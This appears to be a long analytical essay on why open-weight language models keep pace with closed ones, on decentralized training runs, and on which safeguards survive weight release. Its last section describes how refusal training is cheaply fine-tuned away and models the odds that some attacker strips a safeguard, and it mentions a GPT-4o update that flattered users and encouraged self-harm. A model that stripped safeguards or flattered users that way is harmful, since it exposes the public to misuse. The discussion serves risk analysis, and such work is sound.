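If open-weight models stay four months behind closed ones for two years, they have improved just as fast. This might be because individual contributors supply the ideas, because the open-weight laboratories learn from one another, or because those laboratories' stocks of chips grow as fast as everyone else's. The open-weight laboratories might also be distilling closed models, in which case the closed laboratories set the pace and the lag is the time it takes to copy their models.

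The lag also doesn't reflect improvements that help open and closed models equally. Suppose an outsider publishes a method that halves the computing needed for a given result, and every laboratory adopts it. If efficiency was otherwise improving fourfold a year, the method gives everyone six months of progress, but the lag doesn't change. To find out who is responsible for progress, we have to trace particular improvements to the people who made them.

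### Two methods that started with outsiders

One such improvement is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. For years most laboratories used AdamW, which sizes the change to each weight separately. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, who did not work at any of the large laboratories, published code for Muon, which treats a whole table of weights at once. The raw correction to a table is usually large in a few directions and very small in the others. Muon makes the corrections roughly equal in size, so the model also learns from the small ones.

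Jordan tested Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA chips. It beat the previous record by a factor of 1.35. Even at this stage he had help. His write-up that December had six co-authors, two of them at MIT, and Muon built on Shampoo, an optimizer Google researchers had published in 2018. Jordan soon joined OpenAI.

Moonshot then adapted Muon to large models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that some weights grew too large during longer runs. Moonshot's researchers added a step that steadily shrinks the weights and another that adjusts the size of each update to the shape of each table of weights. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the computing AdamW needed.

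When Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, the scores that determine which parts of a text the model attends to sometimes became enormous, which was a new fault. Moonshot's engineers added a rule that shrinks the responsible weights whenever this happens, and K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. Z.ai also used Muon, for GLM-4.5. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, rates Muon's twofold saving as about equal to AdamW's gain over the simpler method that preceded it.

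The other case is context extension, which lets a model handle longer texts than those it was trained on. Many models represent word order by rotating pairs of numbers, some faster than others, through an angle that grows with each word's position. If a model was trained on texts of 2,048 fragments, longer texts produce angles outside its training range, and its output soon turns to nonsense. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev worked around this by scaling the positions down to fit that range, for example dividing each by four for a text four times as long. Researchers at Meta published the same idea at almost the same time.

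Squeezing everything makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. Within days, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a fix that slows the slowest pair by the full factor of four, leaves the fastest pair alone, and slows the others by amounts in between. Because the fast pairs separate neighbouring words, the model can still tell those words apart. The change worked on Meta's LLaMA without fine-tuning. Bloc97, whose name is Bowen Peng, then wrote a paper with Jeffrey Quesnelle, Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole that refined the idea into a method called YaRN, which needed a tenth as much training text as earlier methods.

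Commercial laboratories soon adopted YaRN. DeepSeek used it to extend DeepSeek-V3's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and Alibaba and Moonshot used it in Qwen and Kimi K2. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss also lists it.

Both cases support individual contributors as an explanation more strongly than any count of repositories or downloads could. But we are looking only at methods that succeeded, so we can't tell how many others failed or how much of the total progress came from outside contributors. Companies also did much of the work of making Muon usable on a trillion-parameter model.

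The two cases depended on open weights to different degrees. Peng needed a model whose internal workings he could change, and LLaMA's weights had been circulating since March. Jordan trained small models from scratch, which required open code and data but not released weights, so Muon would probably exist even if every leading model had been closed.

Jordan and Peng could also test their ideas with little computing power, but many ideas are harder to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves only 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. Somebody with one graphics card would probably measure the 10% saving and drop the design. Outsiders are therefore more likely to find methods that already work at small scale, and someone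 with a cluster has to check whether those methods still work at large scale.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen used the term "collective invention" to describe how an industry improved quickly although hardly anyone in it did research. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, ironmasters in the Cleveland district of north-east England raised their blast furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 and more than doubled the temperature of the air they blew in, which saved fuel. Someone building a new furnace would make it a little taller than the neighbours' and tell them how it performed, in conversation or at a meeting of engineers, and the next builder would start from there.

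Allen suggested three reasons why firms would help their competitors. Engineers wanted a reputation, and tall furnaces were hard to keep secret. Many owners also held local iron ore, which became more valuable as the district's furnaces improved. Alibaba and NVIDIA are in a similar position to these owners, since better open models bring Alibaba cloud customers and NVIDIA chip sales.

Open-weight laboratories share methods much as the ironmakers of Cleveland, England, did in the nineteenth century. In early 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a way of training a model on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a separate model to estimate the expected score. Alibaba's Qwen team found that GRPO could become unstable on large models, and in July 2025 it published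 GSPO, which weights whole answers instead of individual tokens.

Moonshot based K2's architecture closely on DeepSeek-V3's. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves computing on long texts by processing only the most relevant parts. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai then modified it for GLM-5.2 to save more. Employees developed these methods, and their managers decide what to publish, so this is evidence for sharing among firms and not for peer production.

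Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, pretrained GLM-5 itself on 28.5 trillion tokens. A theory reported in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* therefore can't be right for every Chinese laboratory. The theory, held by some people in the industry, is that DeepSeek supplies the base model and the other laboratories catch up by post-training it. Z.ai does share designs and software, including slime, a program for training models by trial and error, but it has not disclosed the training data or methods specific to GLM-5.2.

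Sharing explains well why several laboratories with few chips stay close to one another. It explains less well why they stay close to closed laboratories, which read the same papers and publish fewer of their own, unless Gee is right that closed laboratories are slow to use what they read.

### Chips and better methods

Allen thought collective invention depended on investment, because ironmasters learned something only when somebody built a furnace. The equivalent in AI is a large training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more.

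If the leaders' spending grew, say, fourfold a year, a company with a tenth as much would be where the leaders were 20 months earlier. The measured lag is much shorter. Spending on computing includes the cost of serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, but chips alone are unlikely to explain how Z.ai stays so close.

Better methods can make up for fewer chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and public estimates had generally been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that Anthropic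 later clarified that the figure includes post-training. A commenter replying to that post points out that, since the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

Much of the gain in capability came after pretraining. According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

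GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes its improvement over GLM-5.2 entirely to more post-training, using a wider range of tasks and more compute. An open-weight laboratory can therefore improve its models a lot between large pretraining runs.

Kaplan's account weakens the claim that the size of the final training run determines everything. But it doesn't strengthen the case for volunteers, because a company's employees may have found most of the better methods by running thousands of experiments on its chips. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work.

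### When more people help

How much do extra people add if the chips stay the same? Economists answer such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. A standard one, with equal weights on people and computing, is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, L is the number of contributors, C is computing, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows how output grows if L and C both start at 1 and only L increases.

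| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the people | A hundred times the people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in contributors only doubles output, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first tenfold rise. After that, additional contributors have ideas that there aren't enough resources to test. At an elasticity of 2, the same hundredfold rise multiplies output by about 30. The strength of the case for a large open community therefore depends on this elasticity, which most people arguing about open weights never mention.

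Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought far more computing per researcher. Taken at face value, this means that companies readily replace one with the other, with an elasticity of about 2.6. At that elasticity, a hundredfold rise in people would multiply output by about 35.

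But experiments also came to need more computing, because researchers want to test ideas on models near the size of the latest ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore did a second calculation, measuring computing by how many such experiments it can run. The elasticity was then about zero, which means extra people add nothing without extra chips. Their data cover only four companies, and they had to estimate much of the spending and staffing. The two results are so far apart that the study can't settle whether a larger community would help. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt with an elasticity of 1, a value Greenblatt assumed and did not measure.

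Whitfill and Wu's two results may each be right about a different kind of work. Jordan could test Muon in minutes on eight chips, so for ideas like that, the number of people experimenting probably matters a good deal. For ideas that pay off only in very large runs, the elasticity is closer to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the new people bring no computing power. If the number of people and the amount of usable computing power both rise a hundredfold, so does output, whatever the elasticity. Contributors do bring graphics cards, which help with small experiments, but a thousand separate cards are not interchangeable with a thousand chips wired together in a data centre. The formula also counts only people doing research, and most people who download a model don't do research.

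### Moonshot's need for chips

Moonshot's plans are more direct evidence that computing power matters. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of computing power. A week later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot wanted its next model to be significantly larger and was looking for more of NVIDIA's advanced chips.

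In November 2026 the United States restricted the use of overseas data centres that had let Chinese laboratories run NVIDIA chips without importing them. If Moonshot loses that access, it may have to wait longer between major releases.

If Moonshot releases a major model every six months, and each arrives three months behind the frontier, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, averaging six. With a year between releases, the average lag is nine months. Other laboratories' releases would fill some of the time between Moonshot's releases.

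Moonshot's search for hardware suggests that chips, more than individual contributors, set the pace of open-weight improvement. The company can already use everything that outsiders publish, and it still wants more chips for its next model. But this doesn't show how much slower its progress would be without the outsiders' work.

### What distillation contributes

American officials have a simpler explanation for K3. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in July 2026, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to Egypt Independent. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied distillation in an interview with Chinese state media. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that Kratsios also suggested Moonshot had got around the export controls on NVIDIA's chips, and that the Commerce Department was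 investigating. If both accusations are true, K3 is evidence that chips matter as well as distillation.

The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and was then offline for nearly three weeks, and K3 was in heavy use by July 21. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers and used them in the last stage of post-training, but it could hardly have designed and pretrained a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. DIGITIMES traces K3's architecture and training methods to work that Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, described in March. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more, since Moonshot would have had longer to use them.

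In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 17 billion, or about 0.1% of what Moonshot used to pretrain K2. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could be a large part of the data for post-training, where a small number of good examples can change a model a great deal. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count, and the company benefits from limits on its Chinese competitors.

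An experiment by DeepSeek shows how much distillation can improve a model in post-training. In 2025 its researchers trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. They trained one on problems by trial and error, and it scored 47% on a mathematics competition. They trained the other on written reasoning from DeepSeek's much larger R1, and it scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

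This is good evidence that distillation can keep a follower close behind a leader. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, whereas closed services usually hide or summarize theirs. Lambert mentions a recent paper describing simple ways to extract the hidden reasoning, and wonders why American laboratories haven't stopped this themselves. Greg Brockman of OpenAI seems to agree that the remedy lies with the laboratories. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

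The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that once one Chinese developer has distilled a closed model's abilities into an open model, others can freely distil from that open model. Distilling from a closed model also saves Chinese laboratories computing power, because the closed company's chips generate the training data. Distillation therefore partly substitutes for chips, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to the pace of improvement.

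Closed laboratories can't easily stop all distillation of their models. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that blocking direct attacks may be fairly simple, but a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model.

Lambert doubts that distillation is the main reason for GLM-5.3's success. Distillation supplies examples of good answers, but a laboratory still needs automatically scored practice tasks, the software to run them in huge numbers, and the skill to combine them. Lambert also cites reports that American data companies are selling such tasks to Chinese laboratories. If so, some of the catching up comes from buying training material rather than from volunteers or from copying other models.

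### Evidence that would separate the explanations

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, suggest asking what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese models' abilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and espionage. A laboratory that mostly copies would slow down soon after its teachers did, whereas one that mostly relies on its own work would catch up. Anthropic has put off its next pretraining run until January 2027, but a delay of a few weeks is too short to show up in a lag that nobody can measure to within a month.

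The restrictions on chips might test whether access to chips sets the pace of improvement. If Moonshot's releases come much further apart while laboratories with other sources of computing keep to their usual pace, that would be strong evidence that it does. The result will be hard to interpret if American companies also block distillation over the same months, since both changes would slow Moonshot down.

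The best test of distillation's effect would be to train two copies of one base model with the same amount of compute, giving only one of them the closed model's answers. DeepSeek did roughly this with its own models. Moonshot could do it for K3, though it has little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could look for indirect signs, such as whether an open model's lag behind closed models shrinks soon after a closed laboratory starts showing more of its model's reasoning.

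Something like an audit could measure individual contributions. Researchers could list the methods in a model's technical report, trace each to the people who first published it, and retrain a medium-sized model without it to see how much more computing the same result takes. Moonshot's comparison of Muon with AdamW already does this for one method. The retraining would be expensive, and it would undervalue methods that matter only in very large runs. A closed laboratory would also have to allow the same audit of one of its models. If that model contained as many outside methods as Kimi does, outsiders would be speeding up the whole field without helping open-weight models catch up.

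## Whether scattered contributors can train a large model

If outsiders could pretrain a large model, open-weight AI would no longer depend on companies that may stop releasing weights. Pretraining fits Benkler's conditions worst, because it takes thousands of expensive chips working closely together. People have tried to get around this by sharing one big computer or by linking many smaller ones over the internet.

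### Many people, one computer

BLOOM is the best-known model that a large volunteer group trained on a shared machine. Participants in the BigScience workshop formed working groups on its data, design, testing and licence. A French public grant gave them time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where 384 NVIDIA A100 chips trained the model between March and July 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The volunteers could supply knowledge of those languages, but the computing time, worth about €3 million, came from the state.

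Marin, which Stanford researchers launched in 2025, works more like a software project. Somebody proposes an experiment on a public GitHub page and submits the code, others criticize it, and approved experiments run on chips that Google provides. Marin's first 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 12.7 trillion tokens and beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 tests.

Both projects let outsiders influence a base model before training, which people who fine-tune Qwen can't do. But both depend on a lender for computing power, and neither the French state nor Google has lent enough to train a frontier model.

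### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different batches of text and combine their corrections at every step, so that every copy of the model stays identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips may have to update one another several times a second.

If a model has 10 billion parameters and the correction to each parameter takes two bytes, a machine has to exchange 20 gigabytes at every training step. Over a 100-megabit internet connection, that takes almost 27 minutes, so sending the data for a run of 100,000 steps would take about five years. The fastest data-centre links described in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) carry 3.2 terabits a second, which would cut each exchange to a twentieth of a second.

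With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, participants exchange data much less often. Each participant starts with the same weights, trains alone for, say, 100 steps, and then sends only the change in its weights. The participants average these changes, apply the result to the weights they started from, and begin another round. If they also store the change to each weight in one byte instead of two, they exchange 10 gigabytes every 100 steps. On the same connection this takes 800 seconds, or 8 seconds a step.

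The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a real model of this size, computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, or 23 seconds a step. Waiting even 8 more seconds per step would leave the chips idle for about a quarter of the time. INTELLECT-1's links were at least five times as fast as the one in the example.

Training alone for longer is also less efficient, because the copies drift apart and averaging them recovers only part of what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Extrapolating this trend suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single data centre, though nobody has tested this.

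*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from three supercomputers that exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6% to the work, but the model finished with a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained centrally. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. This was a single trial of a small model, but it shows that a run can overcome slow links and still produce a worse model.

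### Whole copies or slices

DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.2 terabytes, which nearly fills a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, each participant would need about 16 terabytes.

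The company Pluralis divides the model instead. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to whoever holds the next layers. This creates a different communication problem, because the results are large. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that passing on the result for one 4,096-token text takes 671 megabits at each handover, or more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. They designed the model so that participants can send the same result exactly using a hundredth as many numbers. The approach is easier with larger models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

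### What the main runs achieved

The table compares the main attempts to pretrain a model over the internet. The figures in the last column are estimates based on the standard rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, except for Pluralis's, which was measured.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Open to anyone? | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers | No | 6 × 10²² |
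| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved machines | No | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 | Yes, with eight B200 chips | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 outside machines | Yes, with a suitable graphics card | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | 48 rented chips | No | 7 × 10²⁰ |

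By the same rule, training BLOOM, a volunteer project, took about 4 × 10²³ operations on one computer in 2022. The largest training run completed over the internet in 2026 took only slightly more.

That run was Covenant-72B, by the company Covenant AI. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Covenant did worse than Llama 2 on five of the seven tests. The models used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does rule out a severe loss of performance at this scale. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI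 449* (2026) describes Covenant as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

Consilience was the first big run on Psyche, a training network built by the company Nous Research. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous planned to train the model on 20 trillion tokens, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four choices per question. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous said the run had succeeded in showing that the network worked, and moved on to smaller experiments and post-training.

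Orion-100B was the largest by parameter count, but its developers stopped it after about two days to save money. It processed about 9,000 tokens a second while training. At that speed, processing as much text as Covenant did would take almost four years, even without pauses to synchronize. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a test of whether the system works and argues that it makes dispersed training economical. Sixteen older A100 chips, enough for one copy of the model, cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant's server. But based on the chips' rated speeds, the Covenant server does about 3.6 times as much computing for 2.5 times the price. Orion's advantage is that someone could eventually join with one chip for $1.25 an hour, although this run admitted no outsiders.

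### Lending chips is different from making decisions

Pluralis-8B came closest to letting ordinary enthusiasts pretrain a model. Most of the outside machines used consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left throughout the 40-day run. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a data centre would. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a centrally trained model, but that model used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure how compression affected accuracy.

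Pluralis still did much of the work itself. It ran the first and last slices of the model alone and kept four machines on each of the five slices in between. If all its machines were of the same type, it supplied a little over half of the computing power. It also admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time, and of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 404 never got in. Such limits exist partly because more copies of the same layers are harder to keep in agreement. Covenant likewise used updates from no more than 20 participants in each round. Neither run could take in everyone who wanted to help, although Benkler's argument for a larger pool would suggest that they could.

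Covenant found a way to check contributions automatically, although Ye and Zhou's interviewees had said that nobody can usefully review a file of changed weights. Its checking program applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve. It also tests whether the update helps more on the text the participant was assigned than on other text, which makes it harder to copy someone else's work. Psyche's designers described checking contributions to their own system as an unsolved problem, because honest machines produce slightly different results and an attacker could hide small changes among those differences.

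But the organizers of these runs choose the model and the data, and the software assigns the work, so participants don't choose their own tasks. Covenant also pays them in cryptocurrency. By Benkler's definition, these runs are closer to Mechanical Turk than to Wikipedia. BLOOM's volunteers owned none of the chips it was trained on, but they had far more say in what the model would be.

Training a model together doesn't guarantee open weights. Covenant and INTELLECT-1 were released with open weights, but Pluralis wants future models to stay divided among contributors so that nobody can extract the complete weights and their value stays with the contributors. In the Pluralis-8B run, the company had machines holding every slice of the model, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model itself.

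### Post-training is easier to disperse

Training by trial and error needs much less communication than pretraining. Many machines can write answers to problems using a slightly outdated copy of the model while a smaller group scores the answers and updates the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a network that anyone could join. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part and that those writing answers used four times as much computing power as those doing the training.

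INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes INTELLECT-2's successor, which has 106 billion parameters and builds on a base model from Z.ai. Prime Intellect, the company behind the series, trained the newer model in one place, so it isn't an example of dispersed training despite its name.

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports a more direct comparison. Nous post-trained the same 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model twice, once in the ordinary way and once on 24 Psyche machines in different data centres. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests and took no longer to train. The two runs used different optimizers, so dispersal itself probably didn't cause the improvement. But the runs are good evidence that slow links no longer prevent post-training at this size, although the base models still came from companies.

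### The gap in computing power

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Covenant used about one two-hundredth of that limit, which suggests a smaller gap for some leading models. The gap is smaller still with companies that release open-weight models. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about six times as many as Covenant's.

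Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but did not expect them to. Covenant, the largest known completed internet run of 2026, is within the range of sizes Epoch AI had given for 2025, so it falls short of 20-fold growth.

Existing networks give some idea of how much computing power scattered contributors could supply. Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak capacity. That is about 40 times what Covenant used and enough to train some models of the GPT-4 generation. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a frontier training run. But Bitcoin pays its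 miners, and a training network would need a comparable way to pay the people who buy its chips.

### What this means for rules about large training runs

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the few data centres able to train a frontier model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that low-communication methods could weaken this assumption by letting big companies split a training run among their own sites or letting communities train models without a central point of control.

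A training run split among one company's own sites is much easier to regulate than one split among scattered contributors, because the company still controls every site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of this kind that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, each using about as much electricity as a large aluminium smelter.

The community runs have been easy to see so far because their organizers advertised for participants and published live results. They also used far fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which European law presumes a systemic risk. The participants are harder to identify. Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 took part, because they counted blockchain identities, which can change owners. Psyche also puts its coordinator on a blockchain, aiming to make the network "censorship-resistant". A government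 could still question Nous or Covenant AI about a run, but if the organizers refused to stop, it might have no central server to switch off.

Better training methods could make a fixed computing limit less useful. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could train a model with that ability in about a year and a half, or in about three years if dispersed training needed six times as much computing. These rates are invented, but they show how a network can stay well behind the frontier and still reach a level that worries regulators.

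For now, someone who wants a capable model without a company's supervision has little reason to organize a pretraining run, because downloading Kimi and post-training it costs far less and gives a better result. Under a rule that covers only large pretraining runs, regulators would record Moonshot's original work but could miss everything other people later did to the model on scattered machines.

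## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Someone who downloads Kimi and post-trains it elsewhere escapes every protection that depends on Moonshot's servers. The only safeguards left are those Moonshot built into the weights and those the person running the copy chooses to add.

### What a developer can do only with a closed model

| Safeguard | Why it needs control of the weights | What remains after release |
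|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | The developer must be able to run its filter on every request | Filters that people may install or leave out |
| Watching for patterns of misuse | The developer has to see the requests | Hosting companies' records, but none for private copies |
| Banning accounts | A ban means little to a user who has a copy | Bans by hosting companies |
| Checking fine-tuning jobs | The training has to run on the developer's machines | Checks by hosted services, which people can avoid |
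| Correcting a fault for everyone | Every user has to be running the developer's copy | A corrected version that people can ignore |
| Withdrawing the model | Nobody else can have a copy | An end to official downloads |

A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone running the model can easily disable them. A closed developer can monitor use, which catches what a filter misses, because a series of requests from one account can reveal a purpose that no single request does. It can also ask customers who they are before giving them access.

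Even a closed developer has difficulty checking fine-tuning jobs, because customers can disguise harmful training data. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection among the unsolved problems. Thinking Machines accepts that its fine-tuning service allows more misuse than a service that only answers requests, but considers the risk lower than that of publishing weights.

Releasing a model's weights limits the developer's ability to correct it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned all users to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have replaced the copies already in use.

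Withdrawal has the same weakness. A Hugging Face user with no connection to Thinking Machines maintains a copy of *Inkling*, as the model's licence allows. If Thinking Machines deleted its files, people could still get the model from that copy.

A developer could keep some control of a model by publishing most of its layers and running the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back. Another scheme encrypts the published model so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Users couldn't run the whole model independently under either scheme, so both are alternatives to releasing weights.

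An organization that runs an AI agent can also protect itself without relying on the developer, by limiting which files the agent may open and keeping it in an isolated computing environment. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face emphasizes such measures in an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. They protect an organization from its own agent, but they don't stop an attacker who sets up an agent and gives it every permission it needs.

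Refusal training is part of the weights, so it survives release, but people can undo it cheaply. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of open-weight text models were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### One success is enough

Dispersed contributors have trouble improving a base model together because somebody has to combine their work. But one person can remove a safeguard alone, and anyone with the hardware can then run the altered copy without further work on it.

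Suppose that 5,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of removing a safeguard and sharing the result. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real chances. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. With 100 people, it would be about 10%. In the earlier bell-curve example of the allocation gain, going from 100 people to 5,000 raises the best person's output by only about 13%. A larger pool therefore helps far more with a task that needs a single success than with one where quality has to keep rising.

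The result depends heavily on the word "independent". In each row of the table below, the average person still has a 0.1% chance.

| Assumption about the 5,000 people | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|
| All have the same independent chance | 99.3% |
| Ten experts have a 50% chance each and the rest have none | 99.9% |
| They form 100 groups of 50, and everyone in a group uses the same method | 9.5% |
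| There is an even chance that no available method works; otherwise each has a 0.2% chance | 50% |

The argument is weaker when people fail for the same reason, as in the third row, but not when they differ in skill, as in the second. If a safeguard resists every method anyone knows, adding people who know the same methods makes no difference, so the last figure would stay at 50% even with a million people.

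Other kinds of dependence help the attackers. People publish their failures as well as their successes, and the next person can build on both. Attempts also accumulate, because the developer can't withdraw the model. If only 500 people try each year, each with the original 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 39% in the first year and 99% within ten years.

Sites that host models can slow the spread of altered copies by deleting them, but Casper and colleagues note that these sites struggle to identify which copies break their rules.

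A safeguard can also hold if very few people can attack it. Suppose that removing it takes material that only five of the 5,000 could assemble, and that each has a 2% chance of succeeding and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is then just under 10%. A safeguard meant to last should make removal depend on scarce data or costly computing, so that casual contributors can't attempt it.

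### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most direct way to build a safeguard that survives release is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon.

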